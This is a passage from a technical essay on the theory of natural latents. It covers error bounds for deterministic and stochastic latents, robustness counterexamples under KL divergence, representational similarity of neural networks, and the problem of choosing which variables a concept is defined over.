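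The repair also doesn't fully achieve the original goal. The resampled latent is still stochastic, and the bound on translating between two agents uses entropies and KL divergences, so one can't simply substitute Jensen-Shannon errors. Lorell wrote that he and Wentworth weren't sure whether to switch everything to the new measure.

### Two trivial latents that always score fairly well

In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (January 2026), Harwood and Gillen returned to KL divergence and asked how bad the best deterministic latent can be. They began with latents that require no insight into the data.

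As in the toy gas, a constant fails only at mediation, where it leaves all of I(X1;X2) unexplained. A copy of X1 fails only at redundancy, where its error is H(X1|X2), the part of X1 that X2 doesn't reveal. A copy of X2 has the error H(X2|X1) in the same way. So for any two observables at all, some deterministic latent has a total error of at most

min[ I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2), H(X2|X1) ]

Two fair bits that agree 90 per cent of the time, like the temperature and the thermometer reading in the first example, share 0.53 bits of information. A constant latent therefore has an error of 0.53 bits, while a copy of one of the two has an error of 0.47 bits. A natural latent for them with a total error of 0.47 bits would be no better than that copy.

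Redundancy alone can be even easier to satisfy. Any function of X1 and X2 has redundancy errors of at most H(X2|X1) and H(X1|X2), because once one observable is known, the only remaining uncertainty comes from the other. If the two observables are nearly identical, such as consecutive frames of a video, then every feature computed from them, even a meaningless one, passes the redundancy test.

The baseline is a minimum standard, and real natural latents can do far better. In the toy gas, the chunks share 1 bit and each has 2 bits of private detail, so the baseline is 1 bit, while temperature has no error. A comment on Harwood and Gillen's post generalizes this with two strings of 2k random bits each, which have the same first half and independent second halves. Every term in the baseline is then k bits, but the shared half is a perfect natural latent. For two large pieces of an image, the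 baseline may be thousands of bits, so a latent could beat it and still have a large error.

For two fair bits, Harwood and Gillen's numerical searches found no deterministic latent that beats the baseline, but stochastic latents do. For the bits that agree 90 per cent of the time, let Λ match their common value 95 per cent of the time when they agree and be a coin toss when they disagree. Its mediation error is 0.08 bits and its stochastic redundancy errors are just under 0.10 bits each, for a total of 0.27 bits. The best deterministic latent has a total error of 0.47 bits, 1.74 times as much. Under the deterministic definition, Λ would have redundancy errors of 0.45 bits each, because neither bit comes close to determining its value.

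The worst ratio Harwood and Gillen found was about 1.82. They nearly proved that this is the worst possible ratio for pairs of fair bits, and tens of hours of automated searches over other small cases found nothing worse. They took this as moderately strong evidence for the conjecture. They said they had no good leads on a general proof, but suggested that an automated theorem prover might find one in the next year or two.

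### The proof of August 2026

It took seven months. Lorell spent about a month getting language models to search for a proof and write it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The result settles the conjecture for two observables with finitely many values. For any such pair there is a deterministic latent Γ that satisfies

total deterministic error of Γ ≤ C × total stochastic error of Λ

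for every latent Λ, where C is the same constant in all cases. The first proof gave C = 1771. Another researcher, who had independently written a formal statement of the conjecture, confirmed that the proof establishes that statement too. Further work with AI models has reduced C to 96, and a separate result shows that it can't be lower than 1.948. There is also a version for more than two observables, with a constant that depends on how many there are.

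With C = 96, the theorem guarantees a total error below one bit only if the stochastic errors add up to less than about 0.01 bits. For the two bits that agree 90 per cent of the time, the stochastic latent's error of 0.27 bits gives a bound of about 26 bits, whereas copying one bit gives an error of only 0.47 bits. If the true constant is close to 2, as the numerical searches suggest, stochastic errors of up to half a bit would be enough to guarantee a total error below one bit.

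The theorem also bounds only the sum of the errors. Requiring a deterministic latent to mediate at least as well as the stochastic one can make its redundancy error much larger. For the same two bits, suppose a stochastic latent reveals the first bit 1 per cent of the time and is otherwise blank. It explains slightly more of the dependence than a constant does, and its redundancy errors total only 0.005 bits. Any deterministic latent that mediates as well has redundancy errors of at least 0.47 bits, about a hundred times as much.

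If a researcher finds activations in a network with very small stochastic errors, the theorem implies that a deterministic natural latent exists. By the two-variable bound, this latent is approximately a function of those activations. Unlike the activations themselves, it is guaranteed to translate into any other mediating model. But the proof doesn't construct the latent, so the researcher would still have to find the function.

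The total on the right-hand side also includes the mediation error. A single feature usually leaves unexplained much of what two halves of a photograph share, so its mediation error alone, multiplied by 96, makes the guarantee empty. *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* (May 2025) poses the related question of whether any two observables have a deterministic latent that approximately captures everything they hold redundantly. This question fits single features better because it does not require mediation.

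## What if the network has learned the data only approximately?

The theorems allow for errors in mediation and redundancy, but they assume that both agents make identical predictions. A trained network's predictions only approximately match the data and the predictions of other networks. The usual measure of closeness is KL divergence, because minimising the standard training loss also minimises the KL divergence between the data and the network's predictions. However, a small divergence can add a large error to the conclusion, as Wentworth and Lorell themselves showed with a counterexample.

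### The million-bit channel

In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), the observables are the input X1 and output X2 of a communication channel. Each is a string of N bits, where N is one million, and the input bits are random. The output is a copy of the input if the channel works, and a random string independent of the input if it is broken.

Alice is almost sure that the channel works, and Bob is almost sure that it is broken. Each gives the other possibility a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion:

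A = (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰) · working + 2⁻⁵⁰ · broken

B = (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰) · broken + 2⁻⁵⁰ · working

Alice expects the two ends to match, and gives each matching pair a probability of about 2⁻ᴺ. A broken channel almost never produces a match, so nearly all of Bob's probability for a matching pair comes from the 2⁻⁵⁰ chance he gives the channel of working. He therefore gives each matching pair a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰ · 2⁻ᴺ. The ratio of Alice's probability to Bob's is about 2⁵⁰, so KL(A ‖ B) is about 50 bits. Bob expects a mismatch, and gives each mismatched pair a probability of about 2⁻²ᴺ. Alice gives each one 2⁻⁵⁰ times as much, so KL(B ‖ A) is also about 50 bits.

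Alice can use the input string as her latent. Bob, who thinks the two ends have nothing in common, can use an empty latent, which is a constant.

| | Alice: the input string | Bob: the empty latent |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the observables | 1,000,000 bits | 0 bits |
| Mediation error | 0 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits |
| Larger redundancy error | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits | 0 |

Both errors are a million bits multiplied by 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits, so each latent is natural in its owner's model to within a billionth of a bit. Yet all million bits of Alice's latent are unknown to someone who has Bob's. If Alice and Bob made equal predictions, the two-variable bound would leave at most two billionths of a bit unknown.

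The errors are small in absolute terms, but the divergences are small only compared with a million bits. Alice and Bob disagree about almost everything they could observe, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their distributions is almost at its maximum of one bit. The same problem arises with a smaller channel of 1,000 bits and a mixing weight of 2⁻²⁰, where the divergences are about 20 bits, the errors about 0.001 bits, and the gap between the latents 1,000 bits.

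A milder failure is possible even when the divergences are tiny. Suppose Alice gives the channel a one-in-a-million chance of working and Bob gives it one in a billion. Both divergences are then below a hundred-thousandth of a bit. But the mediation error of the empty latent is 0.001 bits in Bob's model and 1 bit in Alice's, because a one-in-a-million chance of sharing a million bits adds a whole bit to the average.

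*Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) connects the problem to an older result in information theory. If two people hold copies of the same random bit, both can recover it exactly. If someone replaces one copy with a fresh random bit 1 per cent of the time, there is no information that both can recover exactly, although the mutual information only falls from 1 bit to 0.955. The post calls this essentially the tiny-mixtures problem, but it seems milder, because approximate natural latents can handle the noisy bit with a redundancy error of 0.045 bits, while the million-bit channel still causes trouble when approximation is allowed.

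### When the network's latent mediates exactly

If Bob were certain that the channel was broken, the empty latent would mediate exactly, but KL(A ‖ B) would be about a million bits. If he instead allows a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance that he is wrong, the divergence falls to 50 bits and his mediation error rises by less than a billionth of a bit. The counterexample depends on allowing this small error, so it doesn't work if Bob's latent has to mediate exactly.

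A rule that Wentworth and Lorell use in their proofs shows why. Take Bob's way of assigning latent values to observations, and apply it with Alice's probabilities. The mediation error is then the smallest KL divergence between the result and any distribution in which the latent mediates exactly. Bob's own distribution is one of these, so the error is at most KL(A ‖ B). The two-variable bound becomes

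H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ KL(A ‖ B) + r1 + r2

where Λ is Bob's latent and Λ′ is Alice's. Any exact mediator in Bob's model of the channel therefore leaves at most about 50 of Alice's million bits unknown.

For claims about whole layers, the premise of equal predictions can therefore be relaxed without much harm, since a layer like the one in the gas example mediates exactly in the network's own model. If Alice's probabilities are the true ones, the divergence is the network's excess loss, which is how many bits higher its loss is than that of the best possible predictions. In the toy gas, if a network has an excess loss of 0.05 bits, then at most 0.05 of the temperature's 1 bit is unknown to someone who has the layer's activations.

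The excess loss adds up as the observable gets larger. A language model with an excess loss of 0.01 bits per token (a word or piece of a word) has an excess loss of 10 bits over 1,000 tokens, which is too much for the bound to be useful for most single concepts. The argument also doesn't cover single features, which mediate only roughly at best.

### The remedies that Wentworth and Lorell considered

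One option is to measure closeness differently, since two distributions can evidently have a small KL divergence without being similar. Wentworth and Lorell were reluctant to do this because KL divergence fits well with the information theory and thermodynamics they hoped to use later. The Jensen-Shannon divergence would reveal the difference in the original example, but not in the version where both agents think the channel is nearly always broken, because there it is only half a millionth of a bit.

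They also considered a stricter requirement on the latent. Each agent could redraw X1 from its probabilities given X2, redraw X2 from its probabilities given X1, and use the two new values as the latent X′. Bob's version is nearly always random noise, while Alice's nearly always contains the string, so the information in the two versions still differs by about a million bits. But the agents now agree, to within about 100 bits, on what each value of the latent implies about the observables.

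A month after publishing the example, they added a general bound for latents of this kind over n observables:

average KL(P[X′|X] ‖ Q[X′|X]) ≤ n · KL(P[X] ‖ Q[X])

The n redraws are independent once the observables are known, so the left side is a sum of n terms, one for each redraw. By the chain rule, each term is part of the divergence between the full distributions P[X] and Q[X], so it can't be larger than that divergence. For the channel, the bound is 2 × 50 = 100 bits. Wentworth and Lorell called the bound mediocre because of the factor n, though they thought many applications would need only a few variables.

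For this channel, a simpler latent works for both agents. It is the shared string if the two ends match, and a blank if they don't. In either model it mediates almost perfectly, and its redundancy errors are about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ bits, far smaller than those in the table. Alice and Bob can use the same definition, although the latent carries a million bits for her and almost nothing for him.

This latent also stays fairly good if the probability that the channel works changes. Its redundancy errors never exceed one bit each, whereas the empty latent's mediation error can rise to a million bits. Wentworth and Lorell's *A Robust Natural Latent Over a Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) is about latents that are stable in this way. If a latent stays natural as the weights in a mixture change, it is natural over each distribution in the mixture.

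The drawback is that Bob has to cooperate, whereas the original theorem is attractive because it lets him use any mediator. A network may well use something like the empty latent.

The remaining suggestion is to build the theory around a single true distribution of the environment, with both agents looking for latents that are natural over it. The agents then don't need to make equal predictions, but they never observe the whole distribution, so one would still have to show that an agent with slightly wrong predictions can tell which latents are natural.

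### Networks that agree and still differ inside

For networks, the corresponding result comes from Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*. They study models of the form

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. Here x is the input, such as an image or the text so far, and y is a possible output, such as a label or the next token. The embedding f(x) is the network's last list of activations, with M entries, and the unembedding g(y) is a list of the same length for each output. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the output's score, or logit. The family includes GPT-2, many image classifiers and several other common kinds of model, and the network that computes f can be as deep as one likes.

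When two such models give exactly equal probabilities, earlier work had shown that their embeddings are the same up to an invertible linear transformation, f(x) = A f′(x). The reason is that

log p(y|x) − log p(y0|x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y0))

so M well-chosen outputs, each compared with y0, give M linear equations that determine f(x). The two models share the left-hand sides, and each embedding can therefore be computed from the other. This requires more outputs than dimensions, as well as embeddings and unembeddings that use every dimension. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions, so it could plausibly qualify.

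Unlike the natural latent theorems, this result needs neither mediation nor redundancy, and it gives the translation explicitly. But it also assumes that the two models make equal predictions, and Nielsen and colleagues proved that a small KL divergence isn't enough. For any positive ε, there are two models with a divergence of at most ε whose embeddings are far from linearly related.

In a two-dimensional version of the construction, the unembeddings are arrows of equal length around a circle, one for each label, and the embeddings of each label's inputs are clustered near its arrow. The second model is made by shuffling the labels around the circle and moving each cluster along with its arrow. Both models still give the highest probability to the same label for every input, but they rank the other labels differently. For example, the label next to "cat" may be "dog" in one model and "truck"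 in the other. As all the arrows are lengthened, the top label's probability approaches 1 in both models, which leaves almost no probability for the labels they rank differently. The KL divergence between the models therefore approaches zero, although the embeddings haven't moved.

| Length of the arrows | KL divergence | Linear similarity of the embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
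| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

(The divergences use natural logarithms, so 1 is about 1.44 bits. The similarity is the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when the embeddings are linear transformations of one another.)

If every input in the data has only one correct label, both models can also achieve a training loss arbitrarily close to zero, so even a nearly perfect fit doesn't guarantee similar embeddings.

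### Does ordinary training produce such cases?

Nielsen and colleagues trained ten classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. In all ten networks, "cat" was next to "dog" and "automobile" was next to "truck", but "airplane" and "bird" were neighbours in only five. In one network, "truck" lay between "automobile" and "ship", while in another it lay between "automobile" and "horse". These two networks had almost equal test losses, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the linear similarity of their embeddings was only 0.55.

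This resembles the shuffled circle, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The two networks performed equally well, but their predictions were not nearly equal. The KL divergences between them were 1.13 and 1.12, nearly as large as their losses. For comparison, a network that gave all ten labels equal probability would have a loss of 2.30. The networks also had to fit ten categories into two dimensions, where several arrangements may work equally well, while large networks have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

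A second experiment was more encouraging. The researchers trained 20 networks at each of several widths from 16 to 256, using artificial data with 4 to 18 labels. Wider networks tended to have more similar embeddings, with smaller differences between training runs.

The most worrying evidence comes from distillation, in which a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher". In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) used images of birds from 33 classes, each with one of 33 attributes, such as the colour of the crest. A linear classifier recovered the attribute from the teacher's embeddings 92 per cent of the time. Students trained to minimise KL divergence identified the bird's class slightly more often than the teacher (93 per cent against 91), but a linear classifier recovered the attribute from their embeddings only 6 per cent of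 the time (chance is 3 per cent). For students trained to match the teacher's logits, the figure was 72 or 75 per cent, depending on how the training measured the mismatch.

Minimising KL divergence is the standard way to distil a network, so this failure is hardly contrived. But the comparison isn't entirely clean, because the students that matched logits also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence. The students trained to minimise KL divergence had therefore partly failed at their own objective. Also, a linear classifier's failure doesn't prove that the information is missing.

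### Distances under which closeness does carry over

KL divergence weights each outcome by its probability, so how a network ranks unlikely outputs barely affects it. Nielsen and colleagues proposed a distance in 2025 that gives these outputs much more influence. For each output, they divide each model's log-probability by how much it typically varies across inputs (measured relative to a reference output), subtract one model's result from the other's, and take the standard deviation of the difference. They then do the same with inputs and outputs exchanged. The distance is essentially the largest of these standard deviations. For the shuffled circles, it stays at about 1.32 as the KL divergence approaches zero.

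If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. A bound of 1 or more guarantees nothing, so for two dimensions the distance must be below 0.25, and the CIFAR-10 pair had a distance of about 1.55. For 1,000 dimensions it must be below 0.0005. In the experiments, distance and dissimilarity rose and fell together well outside the range where the theorem applies, so a better bound may exist.

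The 2026 paper uses a simpler distance d, the root-mean-square difference between two models' logits after centring them on zero. It satisfies

linear similarity ≥ 1 − d² / (Mμ)

where μ is the variance of the logits in the weakest of the M directions that the embedding uses. A direction that barely affects the logits therefore needs a very close match. KL divergence can control d only if both models give every output a probability of at least some τ:

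d² ≤ (4 (ln τ)² / τ) · KL

With 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the factor multiplying the divergence is at least 23 million. Real language models give many tokens far lower probabilities than that, which makes the factor even larger. Nielsen and colleagues also show that using the Jensen-Shannon divergence instead wouldn't remove the dependence on τ. Matching logits has its own drawback, because a teacher's scores for very unlikely outputs may be mostly noise, which the student would then learn.

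### What a usable condition would look like

The shuffled circles don't contradict the natural latent theorems, which guarantee only that some function exists. The models agree about nearly every prediction, and only the linear relationship fails. Each cluster moves as a block, so the second embedding is still an exact function of the first. The channel example does show that the theorems' conclusions can fail. In that example, the agents disagree about nearly every observation, and the information in one latent is missing from the other.

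The channel is also the less likely of the two to remain a problem after ordinary training. If its condition stays the same throughout a transmission, 70 matching bits are enough to persuade Bob, at odds of about a million to one, that it works. Agents who have both learned from the same channel won't keep disagreeing this much. In the discussion of *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, one commenter doubted for similar reasons that language models' training data and human experience differ in this way. Others weren't sure that the behaviour was a defect, since a single decisive experiment can reasonably change which concepts a scientist uses. The risk is greater in situations that the training data barely covers, where one transmission hasn't yet shown whether the channel works.

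By contrast, the shuffled circles require only confident predictions. Classifiers often make these, as do language models when few next words are plausible. Still, separately trained networks often have similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that this similarity may be due to something other than low loss, such as the early phase of training.

The excess loss gives a usable condition for a whole layer that mediates exactly, but a single feature needs a stronger condition. In both channel examples, the mediation error is multiplied by the ratio between the two agents' probabilities for a working channel. A factor of about 2⁵⁰ turns a billionth of a bit into a million bits in one example, and a factor of 1,000 turns 0.001 bits into 1 bit in the other. A limit on this ratio would exclude both cases, and the requirement that no probability fall below τ is a similar limit. Requiring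 such a limit for every possible event is unrealistic, but a researcher could require it for the events that a particular concept depends on.

For the concept of a fox, this might mean that the errors and the person's disagreement with the network both have to stay small whether foxes appear in one in 1,000 photographs, half of them, or any share in between.

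## Which variables inside a network would the conditions be about?

Every example so far, including the fox, starts from observables that somebody chose: two chunks of gas, two batches of coin flips, two halves of a photograph. Mediation and redundancy have no meaning until someone has divided the data into variables. A different division can completely change which concepts count as natural.

### Two particles described in two ways

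*Natural Abstractions* illustrates the problem with two particles on a line that are always on the same side of zero. Suppose a fair coin places both particles one metre to the right of zero or both one metre to the left, and each position then gets a small, independent, normally distributed error. If the observables are the two positions, X1 and X2, then either one reveals the side, and once the side is known, only the independent errors remain. The side is therefore a natural latent, and it carries one bit of information.

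A physicist might instead describe the system by its centre of mass, (X1 + X2)/2, and its separation, X1 − X2. These two numbers contain the same information as the positions. The separation depends only on the errors, and the difference between two equally large bell-shaped errors is independent of their sum. The new variables therefore share no information, and the only natural latent over them is a constant. The side is still easy to work out from the centre of mass, but it isn't a natural latent under this description.

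Cruder changes have the same effect. Adding a copy of X1 to the list of variables means that two variables share every detail that was unique to X1. Merging X1 and X2 into one variable leaves no other variable for it to share information with. Chan, Lang and Jenner allowed that many practical situations might have one intuitively right choice of variables, but they thought this very speculative.

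### Does physics choose the variables?

Wentworth replied that physics strongly favours dividing the world into patches of space and time, because influences travel from each place to its neighbours. A mixture of five patches that are far apart is not a sensible variable, and an evolving animal's senses won't produce such mixtures by default. There are still many ways to describe each patch, but relabelling the states of X1 in any reversible way leaves both errors unchanged, because mutual information and entropy depend only on the probabilities.

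One of the review's authors was tentatively sceptical. Physicists often describe many particles by their centre of mass and each particle's displacement from it. This seems a reasonable description, even though the centre of mass depends on the position of every particle. The author added that many small local changes in overlapping neighbourhoods can add up to a change that involves a great many variables.

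A row of 1,000 identical bits shows how this can happen. We can replace every bit except the first with a record of whether it differs from the bit on its left. Each new variable depends on at most two neighbouring bits, and the original row is easy to reconstruct. All 1,000 original variables reveal the common bit, but only the first new variable does, because the rest are always zero. Dividing the new row into halves doesn't help, since the right half contains no information.

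This operation is realistic. The early layers of vision networks contain edge detectors, which respond to contrasts between neighbouring parts of an image, so describing an image by its edges largely removes any brightness shared across the whole image.

The locality reply seems fairly strong for raw sensory data, which has neighbouring patches. It is weaker for text, where a name on the first page can determine a pronoun on the last. It is weaker still inside a network. In a standard fully connected layer, every neuron can receive input from every neuron in the previous layer, so there is no equivalent of distance between neurons.

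### What the conditions would require of each candidate

Patches and words are natural choices for the observables, because a person can see them and a network receives them as input. Neurons, features and layers are internal to the network, so they are usually candidates for the latent. When the candidate is internal, the table uses two halves of an input as the observables.

| Candidate | Redundancy requires that | Mediation requires that |
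|---|---|---|
| Pixels or patches | each one alone reveals the concept | they are independent given the concept |
| Words or passages | each one alone reveals the concept | they are independent given the concept |
| A neuron | each half of the input determines its activation | the halves are independent given its activation |
| A feature | each half determines the position along its direction or curve | the halves are independent given that position |
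| A whole layer | each half determines every activation | the halves are independent given all the activations |

Single words, like single image patches, are usually too small to serve as the variables. One word may show that a text is in French, but it seldom shows what the text is about, so words need grouping too.

A researcher could also treat the neurons as the observables and look for concepts they share. Redundancy would then require several neurons to reveal the same concept, so the more each neuron specialized in a different concept, the fewer shared concepts the researcher would find.

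Whole layers need more care, because it matters what they are supposed to mediate between. As in the gas example, a layer mediates automatically between the network's input and its output. This is just as true of a network with random weights that has never seen any data, so passing this test is no evidence that a network has learned anything. (In a language model, the layer has to include the activations at every word position, because later layers can look back at earlier words. It also has to include any connection that skips past it.)

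A layer need not mediate between two parts of the input. Suppose the input consists of two independent fair bits and the layer records only whether they match. Conditioning on the layer makes the bits dependent, because once its value is known, either bit determines the other. The mediation error is therefore 1 bit. A layer that copied both bits would have no mediation error, because its activations would determine both bits.

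A single feature such as "dog" fails the mediation condition because it leaves out other information that the parts of an input share. Suppose every photograph shows a dog or a cat, in bright or dim light, facing left or right, with all eight combinations equally likely. Suppose also that each half of the photograph is enough to determine all three facts, and that the halves have nothing else in common. "Dog" is then perfectly redundant, but it accounts for only 1 of the 3 bits that the halves share. The lighting and the pose account for the other 2 bits, which are the mediation error.

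### Choosing variables to suit the concept

Wentworth's own account of dogs divides the observables in two ways, each with its own latent, and neither uses halves of a photograph. In the first, the observables are different properties of a single animal, such as its face, fur, genome and bark, and the latent is whether the animal is a dog. Any of these properties can reveal whether it is a dog, and the hope is that they are roughly independent once that is known. In the second, the observables are large random groups of dogs, and the latent is the general properties of dogs. The groups are large so that one three-legged dog doesn't give a misleading picture of how many legs dogs have.

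The problem of lighting and pose recurs in the first division. Large dogs tend to have large heads and deep barks, so face and bark still share information about size even when we know the animal is a dog. The second division has a different problem, because sorting animals into groups of dogs requires already knowing which animals are dogs.

A reader raised this circularity, and Wentworth compared it with ordinary clustering. An algorithm that clusters animals guesses the typical properties of each cluster, assigns each animal to the cluster it fits best, recalculates the typical properties, and repeats. The assignments and the typical properties depend on each other, but usually only a few solutions are stable. Wentworth accepted that choosing which properties to measure is a separate problem. He expects the best clusters to be those that come out the same for most reasonable choices of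 properties. For example, dogs should form a cluster whether the algorithm measures genomes or faces.

That seems a promising answer for dogs. It also means one would have to show that a concept in a network is natural over many divisions, not just one convenient one. The particle example shows that a concept sometimes isn't natural even over a simple one.

### When an exact natural latent exists

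Once the variables are chosen, the exact condition for two observables requires that each determine some common quantity and that the two be independent given that quantity. Information theorists had studied these two requirements separately decades before natural latents were introduced.

In 1973, Péter Gács and János Körner asked how much information two people can extract in identical form from X1 and X2. Their measure is the largest entropy of any quantity that each observable determines:

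K = max H(Q), where Q = f1(X1) = f2(X2)

In the terms used here, K is the size of the largest exactly redundant latent. Two years later, Aaron Wyner asked how little information is enough to explain all the dependence between X1 and X2:

C = min I(X1,X2; Λ), where X1 and X2 are independent given Λ

C is the size of the smallest exact mediator. Mutual information always lies between the two measures: K ≤ I(X1;X2) ≤ C. The first inequality holds because a quantity that each observable determines on its own is part of the information they share. The second holds because all the information they share must pass through a mediator.

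An exact natural latent exists only if all three numbers are equal. Such a latent is redundant, so its entropy is at most K, and it mediates, so its entropy is at least C. Since K can't exceed C, the numbers must coincide. In the other direction, the largest common quantity Q always satisfies

I(X1;X2) = H(Q) + I(X1;X2|Q)

so if K equals the mutual information, the last term is zero and Q mediates.

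| Observables | K (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | C (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two chunks of the toy gas | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two fair bits that agree 90 per cent of the time | 0 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Two bell-shaped brightness readings with a correlation of 0.9 | 0 | 1.20 | 2.12 |

A diagram shows why the table contains zeros. It lists the possible values of X1 on the left and those of X2 on the right, with a line between any two values that can occur together. f1 and f2 must agree along every line, so Q must be constant across any set of values connected by lines. The toy gas has two separate sets, one hot and one cold. If a hot left chunk could occur with a cold right chunk even once in a trillion trials, a line would join the two sets and K would fall from 1 bit to 0.

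Parts of rich data rarely have an informative quantity exactly in common. For example, the two halves of a photograph share none, because camera noise means that nearly any left half could in principle occur with nearly any right half. Even if they did share one, the conditions would also require the halves to be independent given that quantity, and one imperfectly shared feature, such as the weather, is enough to prevent this.

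Closer agreement between the brightness readings doesn't necessarily help. As their correlation approaches 1, the excess of C over the mutual information rises towards 1 bit, although it becomes a smaller share of C.

Wentworth and Lorell say that the interesting cases usually involve approximate latents. They expect to find good approximate latents in systems whose state separates, after enough time, into a part that has almost certainly stayed the same and a part that has become thoroughly mixed. This is a good description of a gas, but not of a photograph, whose halves share many features imperfectly.

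### All the shared information at once

Suppose the halves of a photograph have an exact natural latent, as in the dog and cat example. The latent then has eight equally likely values, one for each combination of animal, lighting and pose. The theorems guarantee that another agent's mediator contains this latent, but they give no reason to divide it into "dog", "bright" and "facing left".

There are 35 ways to divide eight values into two equal groups, and each defines a yes-or-no variable that either half of the photograph reveals. One is "dog". Another is "a dog in bright light or a cat in dim light", which nobody would think of as a concept. Each of these two variables satisfies redundancy perfectly and leaves a mediation error of 2 bits.

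*Natural Abstractions* makes the same point with a turning gear. Any patch of the gear reveals the gear's speed and temperature, and therefore any weighted sum of the two. Varying the weights gives a continuous range of equally redundant quantities. In his wider programme, Wentworth expects different minds to settle on a roughly discrete set of concepts, such as speed and temperature, but *Natural Abstractions* found no theorem that supported this.

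One reader of Wentworth and Lorell's work argued that this matters for alignment because, if "good" is a natural concept, "seems good but is actually bad" probably is too. A researcher who finds a summary containing both still has to separate them. Another reader pointed out that each subset of a collection of dogs could have its own summary, such as the properties of grey dogs with three legs. A collection of 20 dogs has more than a million subsets. A network can't learn a concept for every one, and the theory has no rule for predicting which ones it will learn.

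One possible remedy is to require the parts of a summary to be independent. This is too weak on its own, because there are 840 ways to write the eight values as three independent fair bits. It works better when the only alternatives are weighted sums. If the gear's speed and temperature are independent and at least one of them doesn't follow a bell curve, the only independent pairs of weighted sums are rescaled versions of the originals. This is a standard result in signal processing, and it is related to disentangled representation learning, whose aims the review compares with Wentworth's. But real features are often dependent (photographs of owls tend to be darker than photographs of gulls), and a network may mix them in other ways than by weighted sums.

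Another remedy, which Wentworth allows for, is to look for latents that are natural once some background information is known. In the example, "dog" mediates exactly between the halves once the lighting and the pose are known. But someone has to identify that information first, which is again a problem of separating concepts. Using different sets of observables may help. The lighting can be inferred from the animal's head, its tail or a patch of the scenery behind it, while the animal can be inferred only from the head or the tail.

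Another proposal is to build concepts in levels. A collection of trees that includes several firs and several acacias has no good natural latent, because two firs have more in common than two trees in general. But one could first find a summary for each type, such as firs, acacias and elms, and then treat these summaries as new observables. "Tree" could then be a natural latent over the types of tree, even though it isn't one over individual trees. This matches how people seem to organise concepts, but a mistake in the lowest level of variables could carry through to every level above.

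### Information that only several variables carry together

Some concepts can't be read from any single variable. For example, no single word in a sentence shows whether the verb agrees with its subject. The simplest case is the layer that recorded whether two independent bits matched. Neither bit alone gives any information about the match, but together they determine it. Such information is called synergistic, and it can't satisfy the redundancy condition. Conditioning on the match also created the mediation error of 1 bit.

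Partial information decomposition is an attempt to measure such cases. It divides the information that X1 and X2 give about a target Y into a redundant part R, which either provides, unique parts U1 and U2, which only one provides, and a synergistic part S:

I(X1,X2;Y) = R + U1 + U2 + S

I(X1;Y) = R + U1

I(X2;Y) = R + U2

These three equations have four unknowns, so one of the parts needs a separate definition. For the matching bits, neither bit alone gives any information about the match, so R, U1 and U2 are zero and S is 1 bit. In general, the values are less clear. According to *Natural Abstractions*, researchers listed the properties that a measure of redundancy ought to have, then proved that no measure can have them all. Many rival definitions followed. In a personal communication cited in the review, Wentworth said he didn't find this approach useful, because it concerns small systems,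 for which he doubted that a satisfactory definition exists.

The problem affects ordinary objects too. A reader asked Wentworth how the theory handles a dog described atom by atom, since the state of one atom is compatible with a dog, a cat or an elephant. Wentworth agreed that this was unresolved and said he and Lorell were working on it. Requiring that the dog be recognisable from each atom alone is far too strict, but requiring only that it be recognisable after the loss of any one atom is too loose, because it would still be recognisable after the loss of a great many.

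He would like a condition somewhere in between, under which most random samples of, say, 2 per cent of the atoms reveal the dog. He hopes the atoms would then be nearly independent, in some useful sense, once the concept is known. But certain codes satisfy the condition without this near-independence. Suppose a secret s and a random number r each equal 0, 1 or 2, and let three variables be r, r + s and r + 2s, with sums taken modulo 3, so that 3 becomes 0 and 4 becomes 1. Any two of the variables reveal the secret, while any one alone reveals nothing about it. Yet once the secret is known, each variable determines the other two, so the secret doesn't mediate between them at all.

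Wentworth thought that in a large system, such codes would need variables that each hold an enormous amount of information, so a limit on the size of the variables might exclude them. This looks too optimistic, because Adi Shamir's standard method for sharing secrets can spread a secret over 10,000 variables of fewer than 14 bits each, so that any 200 reveal it and any 199 reveal nothing. An ordinary colour pixel has 24 bits. Photographs don't behave like secret codes, so an assumption about the kind of data might exclude such codes even though a limit on size does not.

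### Do networks have preferred variables of their own?

Researchers could choose among the 35 yes-or-no concepts in the example if the network's own structure picked out a set of variables. Neurons are the obvious candidates. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, do much of their processing in blocks that apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Replacing the neurons with mixtures of neurons would change what that function does. But between these blocks, one can mix the activations and adjust the weights to compensate, and the network still computes essentially the same thing. The nonlinear function therefore gives neurons something like the special status that locality gives to patches of space.

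Until recently, most researchers thought that neurons were too muddled for this to help, because many respond to apparently unrelated things. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that this view was largely a mistake, caused by weak tools and by design faults in early networks. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90 per cent of these halves had one main job, 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In 2023, an automated study that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

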